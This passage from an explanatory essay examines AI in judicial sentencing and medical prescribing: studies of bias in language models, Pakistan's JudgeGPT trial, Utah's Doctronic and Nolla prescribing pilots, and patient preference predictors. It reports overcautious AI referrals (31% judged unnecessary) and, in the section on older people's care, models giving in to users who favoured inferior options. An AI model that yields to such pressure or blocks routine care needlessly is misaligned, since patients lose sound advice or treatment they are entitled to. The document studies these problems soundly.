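Some influences on a sentence, such as the offender's status, are harder to classify as bias. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested two versions of ChatGPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. In one pair of stories, the offender was either a doctor or a receptionist who stole from patients. DeepSeek gave the doctor about a year more in prison. Gemini and both versions of ChatGPT gave sentences that differed by about three months or less, and the doctor did not always get the longer one. Claude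 gave no usable answers. People in an earlier study had given the higher-status offender about eight months more.

Liu treats DeepSeek's longer sentence for the doctor as bias, and so assumes a moral judgment, that the doctor deserved no more punishment than the receptionist. But a doctor who robs patients may be more to blame than a receptionist who does, because patients have to trust their doctors with their lives.

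Liu also found that all five models rated a student as more moral when a classmate had broken her iPad than when nothing had happened to it. The difference ranged from 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.5 for people. This is easier to call a mistake than the previous result, because being a victim doesn't make anyone more honest. A court wouldn't want this bias to affect how far a model believed a victim's testimony. Liu ran each story only about ten times per model and took the human figures from separate studies, so small differences between people and models mean little.

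The order of the evidence should not matter either. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six simplified criminal cases from Poland, each with one passage suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. The researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to rate the chance that the defendant was guilty, and swapped the two passages in some runs. The order clearly changed GPT-4o's ratings and had a smaller effect on GPT-5.2's. Asking the models to think carefully, explain themselves or act as legal experts didn't reliably remove the effect.

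Judges and lawyers made the same kind of error when they rated these cases, giving higher guilt ratings when the incriminating passage came last. A judge can't forget a file and reread it in the other order, but a court could easily run a model twice, once with the prosecution's argument first and once with the defense's, and examine the case more closely if the answers differed. Changing the defendant's sex between runs would likewise show whether it affected the sentence, though this method would only work for facts that someone had thought to vary.

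Bessis and colleagues used a version of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so even this test is a year behind the newest models. The smaller effect in GPT-5.2 suggests that later models may do better, but the results from Hu and colleagues are a reason to test this separately for each kind of bias.

### How much does closeness to the average prove?

The Haifa study also treats the models' closeness to the judges' average as a sign of accuracy, because individual judges' sentences were typically further from it. As the example of five judges showed, this inference fails if the average is too far from the right sentence, and we can calculate the distance at which it fails.

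Let b be the distance between the judges' average and the right sentence, s² the variance of the judges' sentences, and d the distance between the model's sentence and the judges' average. The worst case is one in which the judges are too harsh and the model is harsher still, or both are too lenient in the same way. The model's squared error is then (b + d)², while the judges' mean squared error is b² + s². The model does better than a typical judge as long as:

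b < (s² − d²) / 2d

In the five-judge example, where the variance was 4 and the program was a year from the average, this limit is a year and a half. If the program were only three months from the average, the limit would be almost eight years. So the Haifa argument has some force when a model is very close to the average, because only a large error in the average could make the model worse than a judge picked at random.

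But doing better than a randomly chosen judge is a low standard when all the judges may share a mistake. If a country's courts punish burglary with eight years and it deserves three, a model that always gives eight will have a smaller mean squared error than judges whose sentences scatter around eight. It will also give every burglar five years too many, whereas a few of the judges would come close to three. Language models also learn from text written by people, including legal text, so their agreement with judges is not independent evidence that the judges are right.

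Two cases also can't show whether a model responds properly to the differences between crimes. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study also listed by the University of Haifa, gives some evidence that models do. It compared models' predictions with sentences that courts had imposed, and found a strong correlation and similar severity. A model that gave every offender the same term couldn't produce that correlation. But the study measures how closely models match courts, so a model that repeated a court's unfair sentences would still score well.

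### What would a test of desert look like?

None of these experiments measures whether a sentence is deserved. A system that completely ignores what offenders deserve can even score better on tests of bias. A program that gave every robber five years would be consistent and show no bias by race, sex or the order of the evidence, and its sentences would be lawful wherever the statute allowed five years. But it would give the same sentence to a dealer who planned a robbery and to the man who carried it out because the dealer had threatened to kill him.

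Researchers could detect this by changing facts that should affect the sentence. They could give a model three versions of a robbery: one in which the man acted under threat, one in which he planned it for weeks, and one in which he broke the cashier's arm. Nearly everyone would agree that the threat should shorten the sentence and the broken arm should lengthen it. A model that changed the sentence in the wrong direction, or hardly changed it at all, would fail. This would be a sentencing version of the kind of test that May and colleagues proposed for moral competence.

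Such a test would measure whether a model ranks offenders fairly against one another, but not whether the whole scale is too harsh. Two countries could agree on which of two robbers deserves the longer sentence, yet one might give them two and four years and the other six and twelve. Their legislatures and courts have to defend those levels, and they can't do it by citing past sentences. If a society had settled the levels, a model could apply them, much as kidney-matching software applies a goal that people have chosen. But a sentence also depends on how much weight to give the offender's circumstances, and a statute can't specify that in advance for every case.

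### A trial with 1,559 judges

A court can also give its judges a language model to work with. Pakistan has tried this on a large scale. It has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its courts had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe a randomized trial of JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. The chatbot searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and cites the passages it uses.

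Of the 1,559 trial judges who took part, 1,197 received the chatbot and took a course on how to use it, including how to check for invented citations. Another 180 received the chatbot but took a general course on technology and law, and 182 took only the general course. Training in the chatbot greatly increased its use. Judges with that training sent it about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for those who had the chatbot but took the general course.

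Court records were available only for whole districts, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts with larger and smaller shares of trained judges, before and after the first course. A district with the median share, about 20%, resolved an estimated 1,848 (6.3%) more cases a year than it would have with no trained judges. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases didn't rise. Comparing districts gives weaker evidence than comparing individual judges, because districts can differ in other ways, but districts with more trained judges hadn't been improving faster than the others before the trial.

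Mehmood and colleagues also had a language model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the course. It chose the later opinion about 59% of the time for judges who had the chatbot and the training, and 42% of the time for judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model's choices about as often as they agreed with each other.

Faster courts can make punishment more just, since a defendant who is acquitted after two years in jail has served time he didn't deserve. But the trial measured how quickly judges worked and how well they wrote, not whether they set better sentences. A steady appeal rate is only indirect evidence about the quality of sentences, because a defendant who can't afford a lawyer may not appeal even a sentence that is far too long. Mehmood and colleagues also note that it may take years to see how often higher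 courts reverse the decisions.

Most prompts asked the chatbot to explain the law or write up something the judge had already decided. In about a fifth, the judge handed over part of the decision, for example by asking what the right outcome was or having the chatbot produce the reasoning. At 212 prompts for each of the 1,197 trained judges, a fifth is roughly 50,000. If some of those were about prison terms, a chatbot may have suggested a defendant's sentence, and the opinion may have read better than the judge's earlier ones.

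## Can an AI be trusted to prescribe treatment?

Sentencing is a single decision, but treating a patient usually takes three. Someone diagnoses the illness, someone recommends a treatment, and someone orders it, often by sending a prescription to a pharmacy. One doctor may make all three decisions in ten minutes. When a woman comes in with a sore throat, for example, the doctor may decide that she has a bacterial infection, judge penicillin the best drug for her and send the prescription.

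An AI can diagnose, recommend a treatment or order it without doing the other two, and each step can go wrong separately. A correct diagnosis can still lead to a bad recommendation, such as penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it. Placing the order takes the least thought, but if the AI does it, a doctor loses the last chance to catch a mistake before the patient takes the drug. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains that US law reserves prescribing for licensed medical professionals, so Utah had to waive some of its own rules before an AI could prescribe.

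### Recommendations in real clinics

Many studies of medical AI use written cases, in which someone has already picked out the relevant facts. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) tested 92 doctors on five such cases, asking how they would manage each patient's care. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors using only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it. But real patients forget to mention drugs they take and describe their pain badly, so a good score on written cases may not predict performance in a clinic.

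A study in Nairobi tested AI in conditions closer to ordinary care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) examined 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by the company Penda Health. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool built on an OpenAI model, which checked their notes during the visit and warned them about possible mistakes. Independent doctors rated the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it.

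Patients whose clinicians had the tool were not significantly more likely to say they felt better afterward. The raters also worked from written records, so the tool may have made care look better than it was by prompting clinicians to take fuller notes. OpenAI took part in the study and had an interest in the result. Even so, the study is evidence that a language model can improve treatment as an adviser. It doesn't show how the model would do alone, because the clinicians were free to ignore its warnings.

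Doctronic, the company behind Utah's first pilot, compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits, according to its proposal to the state, which is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. So in at least 91 cases, the AI and the clinician disagreed on the most likely diagnosis but agreed on treatment. This often happens in urgent care, where a cold and a mild sinus infection both call for rest and fluids.

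When the diagnoses differed, experts preferred the AI's in 36.1% of cases, or about 34 of 95. The study measured agreement, not whether patients recovered, and both of Doctronic's founders helped write it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the study was still the only publication about the company's technology and that nobody independent had reviewed it. The study also covered urgent care, whereas the Utah pilot covers long-term illnesses, for which the right dose can change as a patient's kidneys or heart weaken.

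### What Doctronic may renew

Utah and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025, more than two months before they announced the pilot. The agreement lists 192 drugs, including tablets for high blood pressure and diabetes, antidepressants, contraceptive pills, asthma inhalers and vitamins. The AI can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed, so it has to decide whether the patient should have more of a drug, but doesn't have to diagnose the illness or choose the drug.

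Doctronic left out controlled substances and all injected drugs. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add some injected drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proven safe. Before the launch, outside doctors and pharmacists recommended removing several riskier drugs, and the state agreed.

Some of the remaining drugs can be dangerous. Apixaban prevents strokes by making blood less likely to clot, so it can also cause serious bleeding. A patient who runs out of it because no doctor is available faces a higher risk of stroke. A fair assessment of the pilot has to count the harm from late renewals as well as from wrong ones.

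Pavelle says that 125,000 people in the US die each year from not taking their medication, and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. Faster renewals could help only with that part, because other patients forget their tablets, can't afford them or dislike the side effects. Utah planned to track whether patients in the pilot took their medication more regularly. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, since it had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases.

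### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Suppose a man in rural Utah is about to run out of lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure. After proving his identity, he photographs the label on his pill bottle. The software reads his name, the drug and the dose, and checks them against Surescripts, the national prescription network. If a more recent prescription shows a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

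Next, the chatbot interviews him. The agreement requires it to cover his symptoms, allergies and other drugs, as well as how he takes this drug and why, whether it is working, any side effects and any overdue lab tests. The AI compares his answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or refers him to a doctor who works with Doctronic.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can send it back to one of Doctronic's doctors. A second AI system checks every conversation for errors. The agreement also limits how many times a patient can renew a drug before seeing a clinician in person or by video.

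These checks depend heavily on what the man says. If his doctor told him last month to stop taking lisinopril but didn't cancel the prescription, Surescripts might still show the prescription as current. If he misunderstood the doctor, he would pass the identity check and could answer every question honestly, and the AI would probably renew the drug.

Published accounts of the review phases differ, but under the signed agreement, doctors check renewals before they are issued for the first 250 patients. They check them afterward for the next 1,000 patients, and then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter to the state's medical board, adds that the system must show consistent safety in one phase before the next can begin.

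### Five months of results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred 28% to a doctor. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a lab result. After a second doctor reviewed those cases, the share of recommended renewals that at least one doctor found appropriate rose to 97%. Doctors judged 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

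Fierce Healthcare described the sample as small. The first phase was meant to cover 250 patients, and the pilot was still in that phase in August, so the results probably come from a few hundred requests at most. For 250 requests, the published percentages would work out roughly as follows.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 180 |
| – first doctor agreed | 164 |
| – first doctor wanted more information, second doctor approved | 11 |
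| – neither doctor approved | 5 |
| AI referred the request to a doctor | 70 |
| – doctor agreed that this was necessary | 48 |
| – doctor thought it overly cautious | 22 |

The 91% figure is less impressive than it sounds because most renewals are unproblematic, so even a careless system would often agree with doctors. If the AI had recommended renewing all 250 prescriptions, the first doctor would presumably have agreed with the same 164 and with the 22 where the AI had seemed overly cautious, a total of 186, or 74%. The AI's screening raised agreement from about 74% to 91%, so it detects many of the cases that need a doctor.

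In the table, the first doctor saw a reason for a closer look in 64 requests, made up of 48 appropriate referrals and 16 renewals that the doctor questioned. The AI let those 16 through, so it missed a quarter of the total. If we count only the renewals that neither doctor approved, it missed 5 of 53, or about a tenth. These shares come from the published percentages, so they don't depend on the sample size, but they assume that doctors applied the same standard to renewals as to referrals.

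The 97% figure is too high because a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had doubts about. A second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If second doctors had also reviewed the 164 approved renewals and questioned 5% of them, there would have been eight more doubtful cases.

*Healthcare AI*, a presentation by the State of Utah to the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a sensible benchmark, since no system could agree with both doctors when they disagree with each other. But an AI and a doctor can disagree with other doctors equally often while making errors of very different seriousness.

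The disagreements seem to have been mild so far. About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. Doctronic rated each disagreement on a published risk scale, and rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate". But by the rule of three, a few hundred patients are too few to rule out rare but serious errors. Outside testers who tried to trick the system also found weaknesses, though the state thought these unlikely to harm ordinary patients.

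All the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, which benefits if the state lets it automate renewals. They also judged each case from the information the AI had collected. If the chatbot didn't ask a follow-up question about a patient's dizziness, the reviewer might be unable to tell that the dizziness mattered. A doctor's agreement on the day of a renewal also doesn't show how the patient was doing three months later.

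By August, the state had started an independent review, and Doctronic planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in the year. The pilot was still in its first phase, so the results show how well the AI recommends renewals but aren't direct evidence of what happens when it orders them by itself.

The results, including the 91% figure, could also become out of date if the state's AI office allows Doctronic to change the system. Adam Oskowitz, the company's other co-founder, said it could "tune the system" to approve more requests after seeing which referrals were overly cautious. Some of the 22 patients in the table would then get their tablets sooner, but some of the 48 who needed a doctor might not see one. The office welcomed the system's caution and said it wasn't in a hurry to reduce it.

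### The demand to stop the pilot

On April 20 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They complained that they had learned of the pilot only after it was live. They also objected that every renewal requires reassessing the patient, because the dose may need to change, a new drug may interact with the old one, or the treatment may have stopped working. Patients who keep renewing without this reassessment could spend months or years on the wrong treatment.

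Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that when he sees patients after six months, their health or circumstances have often changed. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) similarly argued in May that renewal requires individual judgment and that the state shouldn't treat it as low-risk paperwork. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

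Utah officials refused to suspend the pilot. They replied to the board the next day that the pilot already met the normal standard of care, because medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and a doctor was approving every renewal. They also invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals.

This was a good reason not to stop the first phase, in which a doctor could block any bad renewal. But it didn't address the board's main worry, that patients would renew drugs without a doctor's assessment. The first phase is meant to show that later phases don't need a doctor's approval in advance. In July, ABC News reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

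Critics also doubted that the state had the authority to approve the pilot alone. A critic quoted in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) argued that neither the federal nor the state checks that normally protect patients were being used. States regulate doctors, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Doctronic regards its AI as practicing medicine, which would put it under state law. Its executives wouldn't tell ABC News whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

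Relations with the board have since improved, at least formally. The state set up a joint working group with the board and appointed doctors and researchers to a wider advisory group on healthcare AI. One of them, the Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello, has criticized the contract with Doctronic as unclear about who is accountable when a patient is harmed. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company gets approval for a limited system and then expands it with less scrutiny.

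### How much does a doctor know when renewing a prescription?

The state gave its critics a fuller answer on May 6 in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's medical record before renewing a drug. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy has supplied. A full record would also show lab results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from a hospital stay. For example, if a woman taking metformin for diabetes has failing kidneys, her record might contain the warning sign, while Surescripts would show only that she had collected her tablets on time.

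The office agreed that a full record could support a better decision, but argued that many ordinary renewals don't use one either. In a busy practice, a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a list of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for people they have never met. In most states, a pharmacist who can't reach the prescriber may supply more of a long-term drug based on the pharmacy's own records. Utah's pharmacists can provide 30 days' worth or the amount last supplied. Requiring Doctronic to have the full record would hold it to a higher standard than these alternatives.

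The office also acknowledged that this comparison was "not a complete defense" of the pilot. An emergency doctor who lacks a patient's record can still examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them, but a chatbot has neither advantage. Past records also matter most for long-term illnesses, which are what Doctronic's patients have.

It is still the right kind of comparison. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, according to one estimate in the memo, and for some of them the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a gap in treatment. An AI that asks every patient about side effects could be safer than a tired doctor who approves 40 requests in a row. But by the memo's own account, there is little national data on how carefully doctors review renewals, so nobody knows how low the ordinary standard is. A pharmacist's emergency supply is also meant to last only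 until the prescriber is available, whereas Doctronic's patients can come back for more renewals.

As a compromise, the office recommended requiring Doctronic to encourage patients, on their first or second visit, to either share their medical record or have a free video appointment with a doctor. Patients could refuse both and still get a renewal, but the company would record why they refused. The office thought that making patients do one or the other would shut out people without a regular doctor and add little safety, because the list of drugs already excluded those that need routine lab tests.

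That last claim is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin and levothyroxine, a thyroid drug. The memo gives thyroid tests, and kidney tests for patients on metformin, as examples of what a full record would add. It also demands lab results for several other drugs on the list. The case for letting patients refuse is therefore much stronger for someone renewing an allergy spray than for someone whose dose depends on a blood test.

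### Extra conditions for riskier drugs

Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about particular drugs, and the office responded by proposing new conditions for them.

| Drug | Main danger | Proposed condition |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeats | It can itself disturb the heart's rhythm | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Serious bleeding | Questions about bleeding before every refill; only 30 days' supply at first; current lab results; a doctor's visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year after that |
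| Prednisone, for inflammation, when taken long term | High blood sugar and weaker bones | A doctor's visit at 60 days, then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Abnormal salt levels in the blood | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at 90 days |

The AI also couldn't renew short courses of prednisone, which doctors prescribe for a single flare-up and taper off. If a patient on a blood thinner reported unusual bruising or a planned operation, the request would have to go to a doctor.

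In effect, the office rejected a general requirement for medical information and then introduced one for some of the most dangerous drugs. This is a sensible way to divide the work, because a patient on apixaban would still see a doctor who could check her kidneys and reconsider the treatment, and the AI would handle renewals in between. The office also conceded part of the medical board's argument, since it now agrees that a chatbot's interview isn't enough for these drugs.

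Flecainide passed Doctronic's own review and a review by outside experts before the launch. It was removed from the list only after practicing doctors and pharmacists saw the list and objected. If the state had consulted the board in October 2025, flecainide might never have been listed.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has since approved an AI that can start treatment. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reported that Nolla Health launched its pilot in September 2026. Adults with acne can use its app to get a first prescription for a cream or gel without seeing a doctor. The system doesn't treat severe acne or prescribe tablets. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gave the starting price as $4.99 a month.

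Nolla's AI uses photographs of the patient's face and answers about their health to choose from treatments the company has approved in advance. It therefore does a limited version of all three jobs: recognizing the condition, choosing a treatment and ordering it. Unlike Doctronic's AI, it can't rely on a doctor's earlier diagnosis. If a patient's red, bumpy skin is really rosacea, an acne cream from the approved list could make it worse.

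The company said clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. Like Doctronic's figures, this measures agreement, so it doesn't show whether patients' skin improved. It is also easier to agree about mild acne, where several creams may be reasonable, than about prostate cancer.

Nolla's AI could be prescribing without advance approval much sooner than Doctronic's, because its first phase is shorter.

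| Doctor's role | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviews each prescription afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Next 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| Reviews a sample | 5% to 10% each month | A sample each week |

If an AI prescribed for a hundred patients without a serious error, that would rule out only a serious error rate above about 3%. That may be enough evidence for acne creams, since most mistakes would cause irritation or waste money, and a patient can stop using the cream. It would be far too little for an AI that started people on blood thinners. The number of cases a state requires should depend on how much harm a mistake could do, as well as how new the task is.

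August AI's pilot for routine renewals had not begun in early October. Neither had Expect Fitness's pilot, in which an AI will design pelvic floor exercises for women. Bruce also listed a pilot by the company Legion and reported that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on to the state's experiment. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, noted that the three newest pilots could eventually provide care without human review. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported that the state announced these pilots together with outside evaluators. Outside evaluation could address one of the main weaknesses of Doctronic's early results.

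About 40 more proposals were waiting when officials made their presentation to the medical board. Reviewing each one separately would be slow, and companies could end up meeting very different standards. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, wants common standards for deciding when an AI is ready to practice, similar to the training and exams doctors must complete to get a license. Utah's presentation includes a similar option, a "digital residency" in which an AI that the FDA had evaluated would practice under state monitoring, as new doctors practice under supervision.

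A license for an AI would need to be narrower than a doctor's. We can expect a doctor who has passed her exams to notice when a patient with acne also seems dangerously depressed, and to act on it. An AI that has proved it can choose between acne creams may have no way of noticing, so its license should cover only the creams and require a referral for anything else.

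## Can an AI choose as the patient would have chosen?

Nearly everyone with mild acne wants the same result, so an AI that can tell which cream works best knows most of what it needs to choose for them. Other choices are preference-sensitive, such as whether to have surgery or monitoring for early prostate cancer. Even if an AI's medical predictions were perfect, two patients with the same odds could have good reasons to choose differently.

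### The same risks, but different right answers

In an invented example, a patient with a brain tumor has two treatment options. Treatment A carries a 20% risk of death and a 40% risk of permanently losing the ability to speak. Treatment B carries a 26% risk of death and a 10% risk of losing speech. For every 100 patients, six more die with B than with A, but 30 fewer lose their speech.

The better treatment depends on how bad the patient thinks it would be to live without speech. Let w be the badness of that harm as a fraction of the badness of death. Someone who wouldn't mind it at all has a w of 0, and someone who thinks it as bad as dying has a w of 1. Multiplying each harm by its probability gives the expected badness of each treatment:

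A: 0.20 + 0.40w

B: 0.26 + 0.10w

These are equal when 0.30w = 0.06, so A is better if w is below 0.2 and B is better if w is above it.

A father who wants above all to see his children grow up might put w at 0.1. That gives 0.24 for A and 0.27 for B, so he should choose A. A teacher who can't imagine life without conversation might put w at 0.5, which gives 0.40 for A and 0.31 for B, so she should choose B. An AI that always recommended the treatment with the fewest deaths would in effect set w to zero and recommend A to both of them.

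For some harms, w can be above 1. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which most of the seriously ill patients thought that needing a breathing tube to stay alive would be as bad as death or worse.

### Patients who can say what they want

An AI can often find out what matters to a patient by asking. Weinstein (2026), in *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer*, objects that AI doesn't know a patient's goals, fears or tolerance for risk, but neither does a doctor meeting the patient for the first time. The harder test is whether the AI changes its recommendation once the patient has explained these things.

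In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four language models two cases, one of cancer and one of chest discomfort, and added statements of the patient's values, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models acknowledged these values every time, but their recommendations moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average on a five-point scale of treatment aggressiveness. For three of the four models, the recommendations sometimes failed to move in the direction the patient's values implied.

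This was a small pilot in which the models rated their own recommendations. A small shift in the advice may also be correct, since chest discomfort can need urgent tests whatever the patient values. But an AI's assurance that it has considered a patient's wishes doesn't prove that they affected its advice.

Models can also give too little weight to what patients want. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared how 12 models and 25 US-based physicians responded to 50 dilemmas. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go home, and stated what the patient or the patient's representative wanted. Chandak and colleagues used the choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to autonomy, benefit, avoiding harm and fairness. Four models gave autonomy between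 6% and 13% of the weight, compared with about 44% for the physicians as a group. The other eight were within the range of individual physicians. These percentages depend on judgments about which values each option serves. A second group of physicians labeled many options differently, but the comparison with physicians mostly held up.

Physicians often disagreed with one another, while a model asked the same question ten times nearly always gave the same answer. The models differed from one another, but a patient normally uses only one. A hospital that used the same model for every patient would also be applying the same default values to every patient.

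Models can also give in too easily. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested them on 112 cases about the care of older people. By the fifth turn, models had switched their advice in about 45% of cases when the user favored an inferior option, compared with about 15% when the user was neutral. The rates were almost the same whether the user was the patient or a caregiver. If the teacher favors treatment B because she dreads losing her speech, she has told the AI something about w, but the AI should correct her son if he favors it because he has misread the survival figures.

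### How well do relatives guess?

An unconscious patient can't tell anyone what w is. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, most people leave no advance directive (a document recording the treatments they would want), and existing directives often don't cover the patient's situation. Doctors then usually ask a relative what the patient would have decided, a standard called substituted judgment.

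*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies that tested relatives and other surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates separately tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 19,526 responses, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and talking about treatment beforehand didn't help. In several studies, physicians did even worse.

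Newer evidence is similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found that surrogates' median accuracy was 71%, with studies ranging from 33% to 100%. In a few small studies, surrogates did better after discussing the patient's wishes. Relatives may get it wrong partly because they choose what they would want for themselves. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reported that surrogates' own values seem to influence what they recommend for patients with dementia.

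Even 71% may overstate how well relatives know the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and the surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused.

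### Predicting a patient's choice by computer

If relatives know so little, a computer might do as well with information about people in general. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule based on surveys of Americans. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. On the same set of cases, which were easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

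The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a proposal for a patient preference predictor in 2014. As Funer and Hempeler (2026) explain in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds, attitudes and treatment preferences. The predictor would then use characteristics such as age, education and religion to estimate what an unconscious patient would most likely choose.

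In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a version that learns from the individual. Developers would further train a language model on material such as the patient's emails, past treatment decisions and answers to questionnaires. In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues said in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they hadn't yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. Others have tested parts of the idea.

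*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues had GPT-4 predict choices between cancer treatments in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* and choices about kidney transplants in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* Both papers simulated patients using statistics from real patients' answers. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), Sim, Quek and colleagues had 15 people in Singapore use ACPAgent, a system they built on GPT-4o, to decide about CPR in five scenarios.

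| Choice predicted | What the system knew about each person | Share predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CPR, Swiss survey | Background, health or attitudes | Up to 70.6% |
| Cancer treatment, simulated patients | 28 earlier choices | 70.5% |
| Kidney transplant, simulated patients | 5 earlier choices | 80.0% |
| CPR, ACPAgent | Goals, acceptable trade-offs and feedback | 74.7% |

Most of these figures are above 68%, but the questions differed, so they don't show that the systems would beat relatives. The Swiss study compared its predictors directly with the participants' own partners, and the predictors did better. But always guessing the most common answer can also beat relatives, as it did for the stroke drug, so this result doesn't prove that the predictors detected individual differences.

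Sim and colleagues report 86.7% agreement for ACPAgent because participants accepted its recommendation in 65 of 75 cases. But in nine of those cases, the participant had first chosen the opposite and switched after reading the AI's reasons. ACPAgent matched the original choice in only 56 cases, or 74.7%. Giving everyone the group's most popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53. Those answers could be known only after participants had chosen, but an advantage of three cases is still weak evidence that ACPAgent's recommendations reflected individual preferences.

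More personal data doesn't always help. GPT-4's accuracy in predicting cancer treatment choices rose from 53% with five earlier choices to 64% with ten, then leveled off. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) examined predictions of people's moral views on allocating kidneys. Showing language models 20 of a person's past decisions hardly improved the models' predictions, while a small statistical model fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82% accuracy.

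Earp and colleagues are more optimistic because of a study of AI simulations based on interviews with 1,052 people. The simulations predicted those people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. So if people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would be right about 68% of the time, not 85%.

### A prediction is not a choice

A correct prediction of what a patient would have chosen doesn't settle who should decide. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A computer can help only with answering the question. A woman might have wanted her husband to decide for her even though he might guess wrong. If doctors followed an accurate prediction over his objection, they would give her the treatment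 she would have chosen but override her wish that he decide.

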